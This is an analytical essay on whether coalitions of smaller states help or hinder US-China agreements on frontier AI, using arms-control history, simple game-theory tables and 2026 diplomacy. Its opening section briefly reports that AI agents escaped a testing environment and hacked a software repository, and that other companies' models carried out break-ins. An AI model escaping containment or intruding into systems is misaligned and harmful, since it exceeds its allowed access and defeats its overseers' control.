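# Coalitions of smaller states and great-power agreements in arms control and AI governance

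## The two routes to agreement and the AI talks of 2026

States that want common rules for a dangerous technology have two main ways to get them. The first is a great-power agreement, in which the states that hold most of the capability bargain among themselves and everyone else lives with the outcome. The nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are the familiar examples. The second is what diplomats call a plurilateral agreement, in which three or more states choose to accept rules without waiting for the rest. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is an example, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined it.

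Both routes can be open at once, and scholars and diplomats disagree about how a coalition affects a great-power agreement. A coalition here is a group of non-superpower states that act together on one issue, with or without a treaty. It complements a great-power agreement when it makes that agreement likelier, stronger or more durable, and undercuts it when it does the opposite. The question is an old one for weapons, and in September 2026 it became a current one for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

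On 21 September Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" with twenty other leaders. Three days later Xi Jinping was in Washington to see Donald Trump, and on 25 September the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for AI incidents. Neither the United States nor China signed the Call, and none of its signatories is part of the dialogue.

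### The Call for Control

The Call followed a summer of security failures at AI companies. According to the Straits Times article *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their models. In September Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, called for slower AI development.

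The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is fewer than 300 words long and makes three requests. The signatories ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before a model's release and independent evaluation by people who have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They ask United Nations members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

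The most ambitious word in the Call is "verification", which means checking that the other parties to an agreement keep it. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The agency's inspectors visit nuclear facilities and account for the material in them, under agreements that oblige the host state to let them in. The Call contains no such obligation, and the word "explore" commits the signatories to very little.

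The Call is not binding. As the Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), it founds no UN agency, specifies no thresholds and creates no compulsory testing regime, so governments would have to negotiate all of these. Its request to companies uses the word "mandatory", but only governments can make a test mandatory, and its request to governments mentions standards and reporting but no legislation. The Straits Times observed that the leaders also did not ask outright for a slowdown. They asked for less on that point than the heads of three AI companies had a few days earlier.

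Press counts of the signatories vary, mostly because some reporters counted people and others counted countries. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), an announcement in Finnish, gives 22 leaders from 20 countries at launch. The countries are:

- in Europe, Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Ireland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Moldova;
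- in Asia and the Gulf, Türkiye, Kazakhstan, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore;
- elsewhere, Kenya, South Africa, Canada and Australia.

The two remaining names are Petteri Orpo, who signed as Finland's prime minister alongside its president, and Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as president of the European Commission. Some newspapers therefore counted "the EU" as a signatory, but only eight of its 27 member states signed in their own name. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers.

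None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) signed the Call at its launch, although its largest request is to the United Nations. Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil did not sign either. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the Call the day it came out, and the signatories left it open for other leaders to endorse.

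Most of the countries on the list are middle powers, states with diplomatic, economic or technical weight that are not superpowers, though Iceland and Moldova stretch the term. Who counts as a middle power depends on the capability at issue. France and Britain have nuclear weapons, and no negotiation on those could treat them as bystanders. In frontier AI they stand much closer to Canada than to the United States. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) put the US share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5. If those figures are roughly right, the twenty countries behind the Call control at most a tenth of the computing power on which frontier models depend. (The Forum drew a different lesson from the numbers: it wants what it calls "AI bridge powers" to pool their computers, talent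 and data and build competitive models of their own.)

Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, gave this reason for signing the Call: Singapore wants to use AI, but the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation. He added that governments must keep looking for practical ways to bring in more countries, which suggests he regards the Call as a beginning.

The sharpest early criticism came from Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, who argued that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate while the companies carry on undisturbed. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports his view that the European Union and the US government could already hold developers to account if they enforced existing European legislation and the laws against computer intrusion. His objection applies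 at least as well to a US-China negotiation, but it is weaker against the parts of the Call that governments could carry out quickly, such as shared incident reports.

The third request is also difficult because many multilateral negotiations require consensus, so any participant can block the result. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva works this way and has produced no treaty since the 1990s. A coalition can avoid the veto by leaving out the states that would use it, but then it lacks their signatures. The UN already has some bodies that deal with AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, established by the General Assembly, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July and was chaired by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. There is also a UN-backed scientific panel on AI, whose members warned on the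 day of the Call that current safeguards were "unravelling". Neither body carries out inspections. An institution that did would need the United States and China as members, because most of the models it would have to examine are theirs.

### From New York to Paris

France joined the coalition's diplomacy seven weeks later through an initiative of its own. On 9 November Emmanuel Macron gathered governments, companies and researchers for a meeting that produced the "Paris Call for AI safety and security". The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. All except France had signed the September Call, which the Paris text names as part of its groundwork.

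Fewer governments signed than in September, but this time companies signed too. The ten companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. Google, Meta and xAI are not on the Canadian list, nor is any Chinese developer. Four civil-society organisations also signed, including AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's group, LawZero.

The commitments are more specific than those of September. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control. They also promise to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and keep them in a shared public repository. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) adds that developers promised to report publicly on the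 known risks of their systems and to build in ways to shut them down, while governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. But the agreement is a declaration and sets no penalty for a company that falls short.

The Élysée's version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification among the matters that need "tangible and immediate results". The Canadian government's copy of the same sentence omits verification. The difference may be only a slip between drafts, but verification is the issue over which arms-control agreements most often fail.

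According to ABC Color, the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting. The Canadian page doesn't list any of their governments as signatories. Bessent also leads for Washington on relations with China, and ten days after the meeting he was in Shenzhen with Trump.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The US-China talks began before the Call, so the Call cannot have prompted them. Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit in Beijing in May, after which the Chinese government confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on governing it. Both were worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*. By July officials were planning a first session for September, before Xi's visit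 to Washington. It would be the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported, citing Reuters. On 20 September, the day before Stubb and Støre published their appeal, senior officials of the two countries met and promised further talks on AI safety.

The American and Chinese accounts of what the 24 September summit produced differ somewhat. In the American account, reported by Reuters and by Axios (September 2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the two countries agreed to a standing "Super Intelligence Dialogue", a channel for AI incidents, and a further exchange by November. Washington presented the name, which uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, as agreed. The Chinese government said only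 that it valued the American use of the term, and its own statement of 26 September refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune (September 2026) reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The difference in names is small, but a dialogue about AI could cover almost anything, including the American chip export controls that China most wants to discuss, while one about superintelligence might concern a handful of the most advanced systems.

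Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met to create a dialogue in which the two countries can notify each other of threats related to AI, according to a Bloomberg report in Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Even if both sides honour a duty to notify, each remains free to build and release whatever it likes. Such a duty is closer to the hotlines of the Cold War than to the treaties that capped missile numbers. It also needs hardly any verification, which makes it a sensible place to start for two governments that distrust each other.

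Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. China published a readout, but the White House had not done so when CNA published its analysis of the summit, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The American version has to be pieced together from what Trump and Bessent told reporters.

In the Chinese version, the two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports, promised more cooperation on AI. Xi himself spoke in general terms, saying that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*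 (2026), a state-media account. The Call's signatories made a similar point about control, writing that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Agreement this general is easy to reach, so it is weak evidence that either text influenced the other.

The American version is more concrete but less official. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent* for The Epoch Times, quotes Trump in English as telling a press conference on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, from the Polish broadcaster TVN24, reports him saying that they had agreed to create such mechanisms, which implies that the guardrails did not exist yet. Trump had told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they destroyed trillions of dollars of value. The only specific detail came from Bessent, who said there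 was an understanding that humans should stay involved in major military decisions (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters in The Straits Times). The Epoch Times asked the White House for more about the agreement but had received no reply by publication.

The leaders and their officials are meeting, but almost everything else in the bilateral track is still a promise. The two sides have yet to draft the action plan or describe the guardrails, and Trump says they will work together on regulations. The incident channel is the firmest item, since both governments have an evident use for it, but it is unclear whether it has been used to send any notices. The public record consists of announcements, interviews and readouts, with no treaty text, so on paper the bilateral track is hardly more binding than the Call. Its advantage is that the two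 governments could carry out what they agreed without asking anyone else.

There are reasons to doubt that they will choose to soon. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips and on Chinese firms' remote access to them. The Treasury, which leads the AI talks with China, directed and wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to the Bloomberg report in Mint. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, but said in the same interview that the United States "must stay ahead". Guo Shan, an economist whom CNA interviewed, thinks Trump has less room to deliver what he promises because his party lost both chambers of Congress on 3 November. The next test should come in December, when the two leaders are expected to meet again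 at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* in The Straits Times.

### Groups that a superpower leads

A great power can lead a plurilateral group, so the term does not only cover coalitions of smaller states. In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of partner countries that cooperate to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals through chips to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore were among the first to join. Pax Silica is plurilateral by the definition above, since it has more than two members and far fewer than all, but the United States leads it, and a major aim is to reduce dependence on China. Australia and Singapore also signed the Call for Control, so their governments apparently consider the two compatible.

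China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July (Asia Times, 2026). Chinese state media and commentators then claimed that these partnerships had helped persuade Washington to negotiate, because the Trump administration feared that Beijing was gaining an advantage. The claim is self-serving and fits the dates badly, since the two governments had already agreed on a dialogue in May. Still, a superpower could plausibly decide to negotiate because a group has formed without it, and people make much the same argument for coalitions of middle powers.

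Groups such as Pax Silica are poor evidence of whether coalitions of smaller states help or hinder great-power agreements. A superpower that organises its partners is strengthening its bargaining position against a rival, while a coalition like the one behind the Call has no such position. Any effect Pax Silica may have on how American and Chinese officials bargain is therefore little guide to what Finland and Norway can achieve.

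### Three positions

Advocates of the great-power route hold that the United States and China should settle the main terms first, because only they can restrain the most capable systems and because a text written by others may make it harder for the two to reach a deal. A second camp thinks coalitions of smaller states should prepare the ground by working out definitions, tests and institutions that the great powers can later adopt easily. A third sees coalitions as a way to put pressure on the great powers, which works when a coalition makes it embarrassing or expensive for them to stay outside.

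These positions are partly compatible. Someone could think that Washington and Beijing must make the central bargain and still welcome a common evaluation framework from Paris. The positions differ on four factual questions. The first is whether rules that the great powers have not accepted change what those powers do, and if so, how. The second is whether leaders such as Trump and Xi will take up a proposal that other governments have already announced, or would prefer one they can present as their own. The third is how much time and goodwill a coalition takes away from the great-power track, and the fourth is whether either track can reach verification before the technology has changed substantially. Most of these questions can be studied using several decades of negotiations over nuclear tests, landmines, cluster munitions and other weapons, along with about three months of AI diplomacy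 so far in 2026.

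## The case for settling it between the great powers first

The main reason to let the United States and China settle the central terms first is that nearly everyone who could train a frontier model works for an American or Chinese company. A rule about training these models only constrains people who could otherwise train one. If Finland, Kenya and Singapore agreed never to build a dangerous model, their agreement would barely change the number of dangerous models in the world.

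Fewer parties also make an agreement easier to verify. Two states that inspect each other have one relationship to manage, whereas the twenty countries behind the Call for Control would have 190 if they inspected each other in pairs. States usually avoid this by using a common inspectorate, but then they must agree on who staffs it and what it may see. The United States and China can also check much on their own, using satellites and intelligence services that most smaller states lack. The advantage is easy to overstate, though, because the number of data centres to inspect depends far more on where the chips are than on how many governments have signed.

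Finally, if the United States and China agree on a limit, they can use sanctions, export controls and access to their markets to press other countries to accept it. A coalition of smaller states can put little such pressure on the United States or China, although some members supply machines and memory chips that the AI industry needs.

### How large a group has to be

Thomas Schelling, an economist who also wrote on nuclear strategy, made this intuition precise in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). The title comes from hockey players who went without helmets because the others did, although one of them told Newsweek that nobody would mind a rule making everyone wear one. Schelling studied choices of this type, in which each person either accepts a restraint or doesn't, and the result for each depends on how many others accept it.

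The relevant version is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each player always does better by staying out, but everyone gains when others join. Schelling defined k as the size of the smallest group whose members do better by restraining themselves together than they would if nobody did. Outsiders do even better because they benefit without restraining themselves. But once the group reaches k, its members are better off than they would be without it, even if they resent the free riders.

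A simple example shows where k comes from. Suppose that restraint by the whole world would be worth *b* to each participant, that the benefit grows in proportion to *s*, the share of the activity under restraint, and that each member gives up *c* by taking part. A member then gets *bs* − *c*. With no restraint anywhere, everyone gets zero, so the group makes its members better off only if *s* is larger than *c*/*b*. If each member gives up a third of what universal restraint would be worth to it, the group has to cover more than a third of the activity.

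Schelling assumed identical participants, which states are not. But he noted that an actor with twice the effect on others, and twice the exposure to them, can count as two. The table therefore divides the world's AI computing power into 100 equal units and treats each country as a bloc of them, using the Paris Peace Forum's shares from 2025. It sets the value of universal restraint at 100 per unit and the burden of restraint at an arbitrary 30.

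| Who restrains | Share of computing power | Gain or loss per restrained unit |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone except the United States and China | 10 | −20 |
| China alone | 15 | −15 |
| Everyone except the United States | 25 | −5 |
| The United States alone | 75 | +45 |
| The United States and China | 90 | +60 |
| Everyone | 100 | +70 |

With these numbers, a group without the United States is not worth joining, even if every other country is in it. The signatories of the Call hold at most 10 units, so the cost would have to be below 10 for their restraint to be worthwhile. It probably is that low for many of them, because a state that was never going to train a frontier model gives up almost nothing by promising not to, but such a promise also prevents almost nothing.

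The shares are year-old estimates, but smaller states are unlikely to have gained much since. According to Brookings' *Middle Power AI Agency*, private investment in American AI approached $286 billion in 2025, against a reported $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much of the state's funding. Capital spending by five American technology companies will probably exceed $700 billion in 2026.

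One row of the table is awkward for advocates of a bilateral deal, since the United States comes out well ahead by restraining itself alone. Few people in Washington would believe that, probably because the benefit does not grow in proportion to the number who hold back. Schelling's own counterexample is whaling. If enough ships hunt without limit, the others gain nothing by holding back, so the number of ships outside the agreement is what matters. Dangerous AI is similar because a single developer may be enough to build it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that an American pause would buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint US-China pause with no enforcement elsewhere would last until the next developer arrived, probably in a couple of years.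 If they are right, k is close to everyone, and the two great powers can succeed only if they bring in the rest or hold them back.

Other tasks are more like Schelling's example of a lighthouse, which any group can build once it has enough members to share the cost. The public repository of test results that the Paris Call promises is one example. The argument for going to the great powers first is therefore strong for limits on development but weak for work a coalition can usefully do by itself.

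Reaching k also gives outsiders no incentive to join. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) describes a different threshold, the minimum critical coalition, which is the smallest group whose decision tips everyone else into following. Tipping can happen when one actor's precautions make the next actor's more worthwhile. The opposite seems more likely with frontier AI, since the last company still training large models would have the market to itself. Someone would then have to change the outsiders' incentives deliberately.

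### Superpower collusion over nuclear weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed between themselves to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, according to *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015). Scholars had two popular accounts of why so few states have the bomb. In one, the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a grand bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons willingly give up the option in return for something else. In the other, it is a cartel of nuclear states that keeps everyone else out. Coe and Vaynman built a game-theoretic model that combines the two. Some states will not comply unless the superpowers collude to coerce them, but coercion takes so many resources that the superpowers can sustain it only if most states comply voluntarily.

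The bargain and the cartel support each other. Reviewing the theory in *Article Review Forum 68* (edited by Thomas Maddux and Diane Labrosse, 2017), Hal Brands points out that a state is more willing to forgo nuclear weapons if it expects the great powers to stop its peers from getting them. Collusion let the superpowers share the burden of enforcement and kept either from exploiting the other. If Washington alone had punished would-be nuclear states, Moscow could have benefited without helping and perhaps won over a few disgruntled American clients.

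Coe and Vaynman trace the collusion to the trouble that early proliferation caused in the superpowers' alliances, where France acted independently within NATO and China broke with the Soviet Union. They support the theory with evidence from the treaty's negotiation and enforcement, and with data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. Contrary to earlier studies, they conclude that the regime has reduced proliferation substantially.

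The historian Leopoldo Nuti is less sure about the causes. He gives more weight to Soviet worries about West Germany and to the strategic parity that pushed both superpowers to accept the status quo. If Nuti is right, rivals collude once neither can hope to pull ahead. The United States has five times China's AI computing power on the Forum's figures, so it may still hope to pull further ahead. Enforcement was also selective. Brands quotes Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, as saying that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

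The nuclear case is good evidence that two hostile powers can police a technology together, but weaker evidence that they will restrain themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union restrained other countries while building tens of thousands of warheads of their own. An agreement to slow frontier AI would have to restrain its two sponsors first.

### A draft agreement led by Washington and Beijing

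Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, have drafted a possible version of such an agreement. MIRI's researchers think that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, could well cause human extinction. The November 2025 draft would stop the development of superintelligence until somebody can show how to develop it safely, which might take decades.

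The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that could admit others later. The council starts small on purpose, because an agreement is easier to adapt when few parties have to consent. (MIRI calls all the participating states a "coalition", but this one would have the two superpowers at its head.)

The main limit is on computation. Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. The draft prohibits runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. This ceiling is low enough that it would have covered models anyone could download in 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴.

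A cap on computation becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP four years from now would match a run of about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. Their draft therefore also restricts research on more capable general-purpose AI, though they admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea.

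Inspectors would enforce the limit mainly by monitoring chips. Governments would find existing chips through supply-chain records, power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Voluntary registration would not be enough, since each great power would assume that the other was hiding chips. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on chips, and a country caught working towards superintelligence would face sanctions and then other efforts to disrupt the project.

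MIRI expects nearly all other states to follow the United States and China, either out of concern about the risk or in return for security and access to AI infrastructure. That is a large assumption for terms this severe. MIRI concedes that the political will is missing even in Washington and Beijing, and suggests starting with transparency and confidence-building. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 would fit as an early step.

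MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares its plan to a wartime alliance instead of making the usual comparison with non-proliferation. Non-proliferation keeps a weapon from new owners but lets existing owners go on improving theirs. The plan would stop everyone, including superpowers and large companies, from researching or building superintelligence. MIRI also doubts that deterrence can work, because some powerful people would take almost any risk for what superintelligence seems to offer. Its preferred examples are rivals who joined forces against a common enemy, such as Britain and the Soviet Union against Germany, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended a civil war to fight Japan.

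The comparison helps explain why the plan is costly and why it is temporary, since alliances of this type end when the threat does. But Churchill did not need to be persuaded that Germany was dangerous. MIRI accepts that critics could call the AI threat unclear, or not external, and replies that it will become clearer with time. By November 2026 it was still not clear enough to persuade Trump, who was willing to consider safety rules only if they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value.

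### What smaller states would do meanwhile

If only two governments can restrain frontier AI, the others have to decide how to spend their effort. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks they should look after themselves. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that AI safety organisations have tried to use middle powers to influence American and Chinese developers, and that this does not work. The European Union's AI Act was the landmark attempt to regulate foreign developers through access to a large market, but the EU has repeatedly delayed enforcing it. Leicht expects that any company that finds a rule too burdensome will get the US government to fight it. He also expects little from appeals through the United Nations, which has no real power when a major power objects.

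Leicht also believes that these campaigns do harm. He argues that by announcing that they meant to constrain the United States from outside, safety organisations provoked a firmer rejection of international rules and led people to see the whole subject as European. Technical regulation could once spread quietly, but AI is now too prominent for that. His argument amounts to a claim that coalitions undercut great-power agreements, but he bases it on his reading of American politics and gives little direct evidence of a lost agreement. The US-China summit produced an AI dialogue days after the Call for Control came out, which counts slightly against him, though officials had planned the talks for months.

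Leicht recommends that middle powers prepare for a technology they cannot steer by building defences against AI-assisted crime and terrorism, and by planning for the possibility that income moves from their workers to American companies. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

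All of this depends on access to the models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Leicht suggested that countries trade computing power for access. A government would offer an AI company a data centre of about a gigawatt within one to two years, and the company would guarantee in writing that the country gets the same commercial models as the American market. He would rather deal with companies than with Washington, because Britain's technology agreement with the United States went badly after American negotiators brought food standards into it. A company with an expensive data centre abroad also has its own reasons to lobby against export restrictions. For the most sensitive models, he thinks partners would also have to meet American security standards, including on their ties with China.

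The alternative is for allied democracies to own a frontier model. After the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, Anthropic's leading model at the time, Leicht (2026) estimated in *The Moonshot* that this would cost $500 billion over four years. Between $275 billion and $300 billion would buy about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and the data centres to house them. Staff would cost $65 billion, because the project would have to outbid American companies without offering shares that might soar in value. Another $80 billion would fund what he calls bribes, measures such as cheaper electricity to keep the support of voters and industry. Most of the remainder would buy existing AI companies and rent computers until the new ones were ready.

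Leicht warns that his figures may be far off and claims only that they are the right order of magnitude. He would begin with the European Union, Canada and Australia, since he doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would risk their relations with Washington. He also doubts that anyone will build what he describes. In the 80,000 Hours interview he said that he still preferred access deals, and that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the price.

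Others think smaller states have more room than this. The Paris Peace Forum's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* concludes that if countries pooled their existing and planned computing capacity, they would probably have enough for frontier models within a few years, though keeping up afterwards would take much more investment. *The Future's Not Set*, guywj's reply to Leicht, proposes that the same countries pool their bargaining chips and negotiate for access together. That way, the group would not have spent $500 billion if it later fell apart.

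A frontier model built by allied states would complicate an agreement between the great powers, because it would give them a third developer to restrain. MIRI's draft would prohibit such a model. Still, Leicht allows that middle powers might regain influence over AI development if they first became strong. A bloc with its own frontier model would also have a fair claim to a seat on any executive council.

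### Deals that lapse and deals for two

Agreements between great powers depend on relations between them, which change. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021, so keeping binding limits required a new agreement. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns of an arms race among the United States, Russia and China, and argues that rivalry between the great powers is eroding the whole non-proliferation system that their cooperation once supported.

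Advocates of the great-power route can answer that New START was in force for fifteen years, and that limiting AI for that long would be very valuable to people who mainly want more time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted much longer and survived the collapse of the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, perhaps because nuclear states still benefit from having few rivals.

Time gained this way is less secure for AI than for missiles, however. Expanding a nuclear arsenal takes years, and other states usually get some warning. Under MIRI's draft, the chips would stay in their data centres, so a government that left the agreement could resume training quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem but decided against dismantling the chips and the factories that make them. Doing so might make a violator wait a decade or more, but people would lose the use of existing AI.

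The other common objection is that an agreement between two states may serve only those two. The nuclear cartel left its leaders with their arsenals. A US-China deal on AI could likewise let both countries keep developing AI while denying chips to anyone who might catch up, or it could ration access to the best models. Leicht thinks Washington did not seriously consider the effects on its allies when it shut down Fable 5 for domestic reasons.

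Forethought, a research organisation, has published a plan for middle powers that want to avoid this fate. Under the plan, they would help the United States compete with China, demand access to frontier AI in return, and be ready to turn to China if Washington refuses. In the extreme, they would threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Another idea in the plan is to give allies a way to destroy American data centres if they lose access. Most of this leverage depends on competition between the two great powers. If Washington and Beijing settled between themselves who may have frontier AI, a smaller state refused by one could no longer turn to the other, so the agreement that made it safer from AI would also reduce its bargaining power.

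Coe and Vaynman's theory provides a reply. If the great powers can sustain enforcement only when most states comply willingly, they have to offer terms that most states will accept, and MIRI's promise of security and access to infrastructure is such an offer. Even a selfish agreement would arguably benefit people in Finland and Kenya if it prevented a catastrophe. But coercion may be easier for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, since most countries cannot make advanced chips and have to buy them. The United States and China would then need less goodwill from other states, except the few that make the chips or the machines used to produce them. The remaining governments could expect worse terms, which gives them a reason to draft their own before the two great powers finish negotiating.

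## The case for coalitions as groundwork for a wider agreement

Terms that smaller states draft early may also be useful to the great powers. Washington and Beijing have agreed to tell each other about AI incidents, but they have not said publicly what counts as one. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, a column published in the Indian newspaper The Tribune after the September summit, contrasts this with the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, which worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like.

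People who see coalitions as groundwork think smaller states can supply the missing definition, write a draft treaty, train the people who would test models, and host talks in a country that neither great power controls. If twenty governments have already published what they consider adequate testing, legislators and journalists can compare a US-China deal with that standard on the day the deal comes out.

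The need for trained people is the easiest of these to document. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the two governments to send technical experts to talks along with senior officials, and cite a 2024 meeting in Geneva that stalled. Governments have had an international network of AI safety institutes since the first AI summits, but it depends on American politics. The United States dropped "safety" from its institute's name in June 2025, and the network had done the same by December, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

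Evaluators from third countries could also make access easier to negotiate. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that suspicions about intent, access and verification could derail the bilateral talks. A Chinese developer would be unlikely to open its models to American officials, but it might conceivably admit a team from Singapore. Swedish scientists did comparable work on detecting nuclear tests during the Cold War.

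### Starting with the states that want most

Smaller states could do all this informally. The argument for putting it into an agreement, and for leaving reluctant states out at first, comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*. Earlier researchers had mostly studied why states want multilateral agreements, whereas they studied how a group admits new members, including the standards it sets, the order in which it lets them in, and how quickly. They argued that the order of entry can soften the trade-off between how broad an agreement is and how deep. Diplomats tend to assume that a broad agreement has to be shallow, because each extra member may want less than the last. In their view, a group should begin with the states that want deep commitments and admit the others when they are ready to accept what the group has already agreed.

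Suppose four states, A, B, C and D, are negotiating how long independent testers should have with a new AI model before its release. They prefer nine, eight, four and one weeks respectively. A state that joins the agreement loses one point for each week the agreed period differs from its preference. It gains three points for each other member, because members share laboratories and accept one another's test results. A state that stays out gets zero.

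Suppose all four start together, lengthen the test one week at a time, and need everyone's consent for each step. D accepts one week and blocks the second. If A and B start alone instead, they reach eight weeks, where B stops. C then joins on those terms, because it would lose four points for a test four weeks longer than it wants but gain six from having two partners. D joins too, because it would lose seven points but gain nine from having three partners.

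| State | Preferred length of test | Result if all start together (one week) | Result if A and B start (eight weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 weeks | +1 | +8 |
| B | 8 weeks | +2 | +9 |
| C | 4 weeks | +6 | +5 |
| D | 1 week | +9 | +2 |

Both routes end with the same four members, but the testers get seven more weeks if A and B start first. The veto explains most of the difference. D can use it to block a longer test if everyone starts together, but if A and B start first, they can use it to stop D from shortening the test after it joins. The founders also have to invite C before D. If they had approached D first, it would have refused, because it would have lost seven points and gained only six.

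C and D both do better when everyone starts together, D by a large margin. A reluctant state therefore has good reason to call for a universal forum as soon as a smaller group gets going, or to join early and keep the terms weak. The G20's experience suggests what an inclusive start produces. Its innovation ministers, including China's, issued a consensus statement on emerging technologies on 2 September 2026. Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) lists what they agreed on, and few governments would object to any of it: pro-innovation policy, workforce development, intellectual property, standards and investment in supply chains.

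### Whether a superpower would join

The scheme works only if latecomers gain more from membership than they lose by accepting the terms. If D were a superpower that valued each partner at two points, it would gain six points from joining, lose seven by accepting the terms, and stay out. The founders could then shorten the test to six weeks. That would leave D one point ahead, and the test would still be far longer than the one week that an inclusive start would produce. A coalition with deep terms has room to make some concessions. But if D placed no value on the partners, it would refuse any test longer than the one it already wanted.

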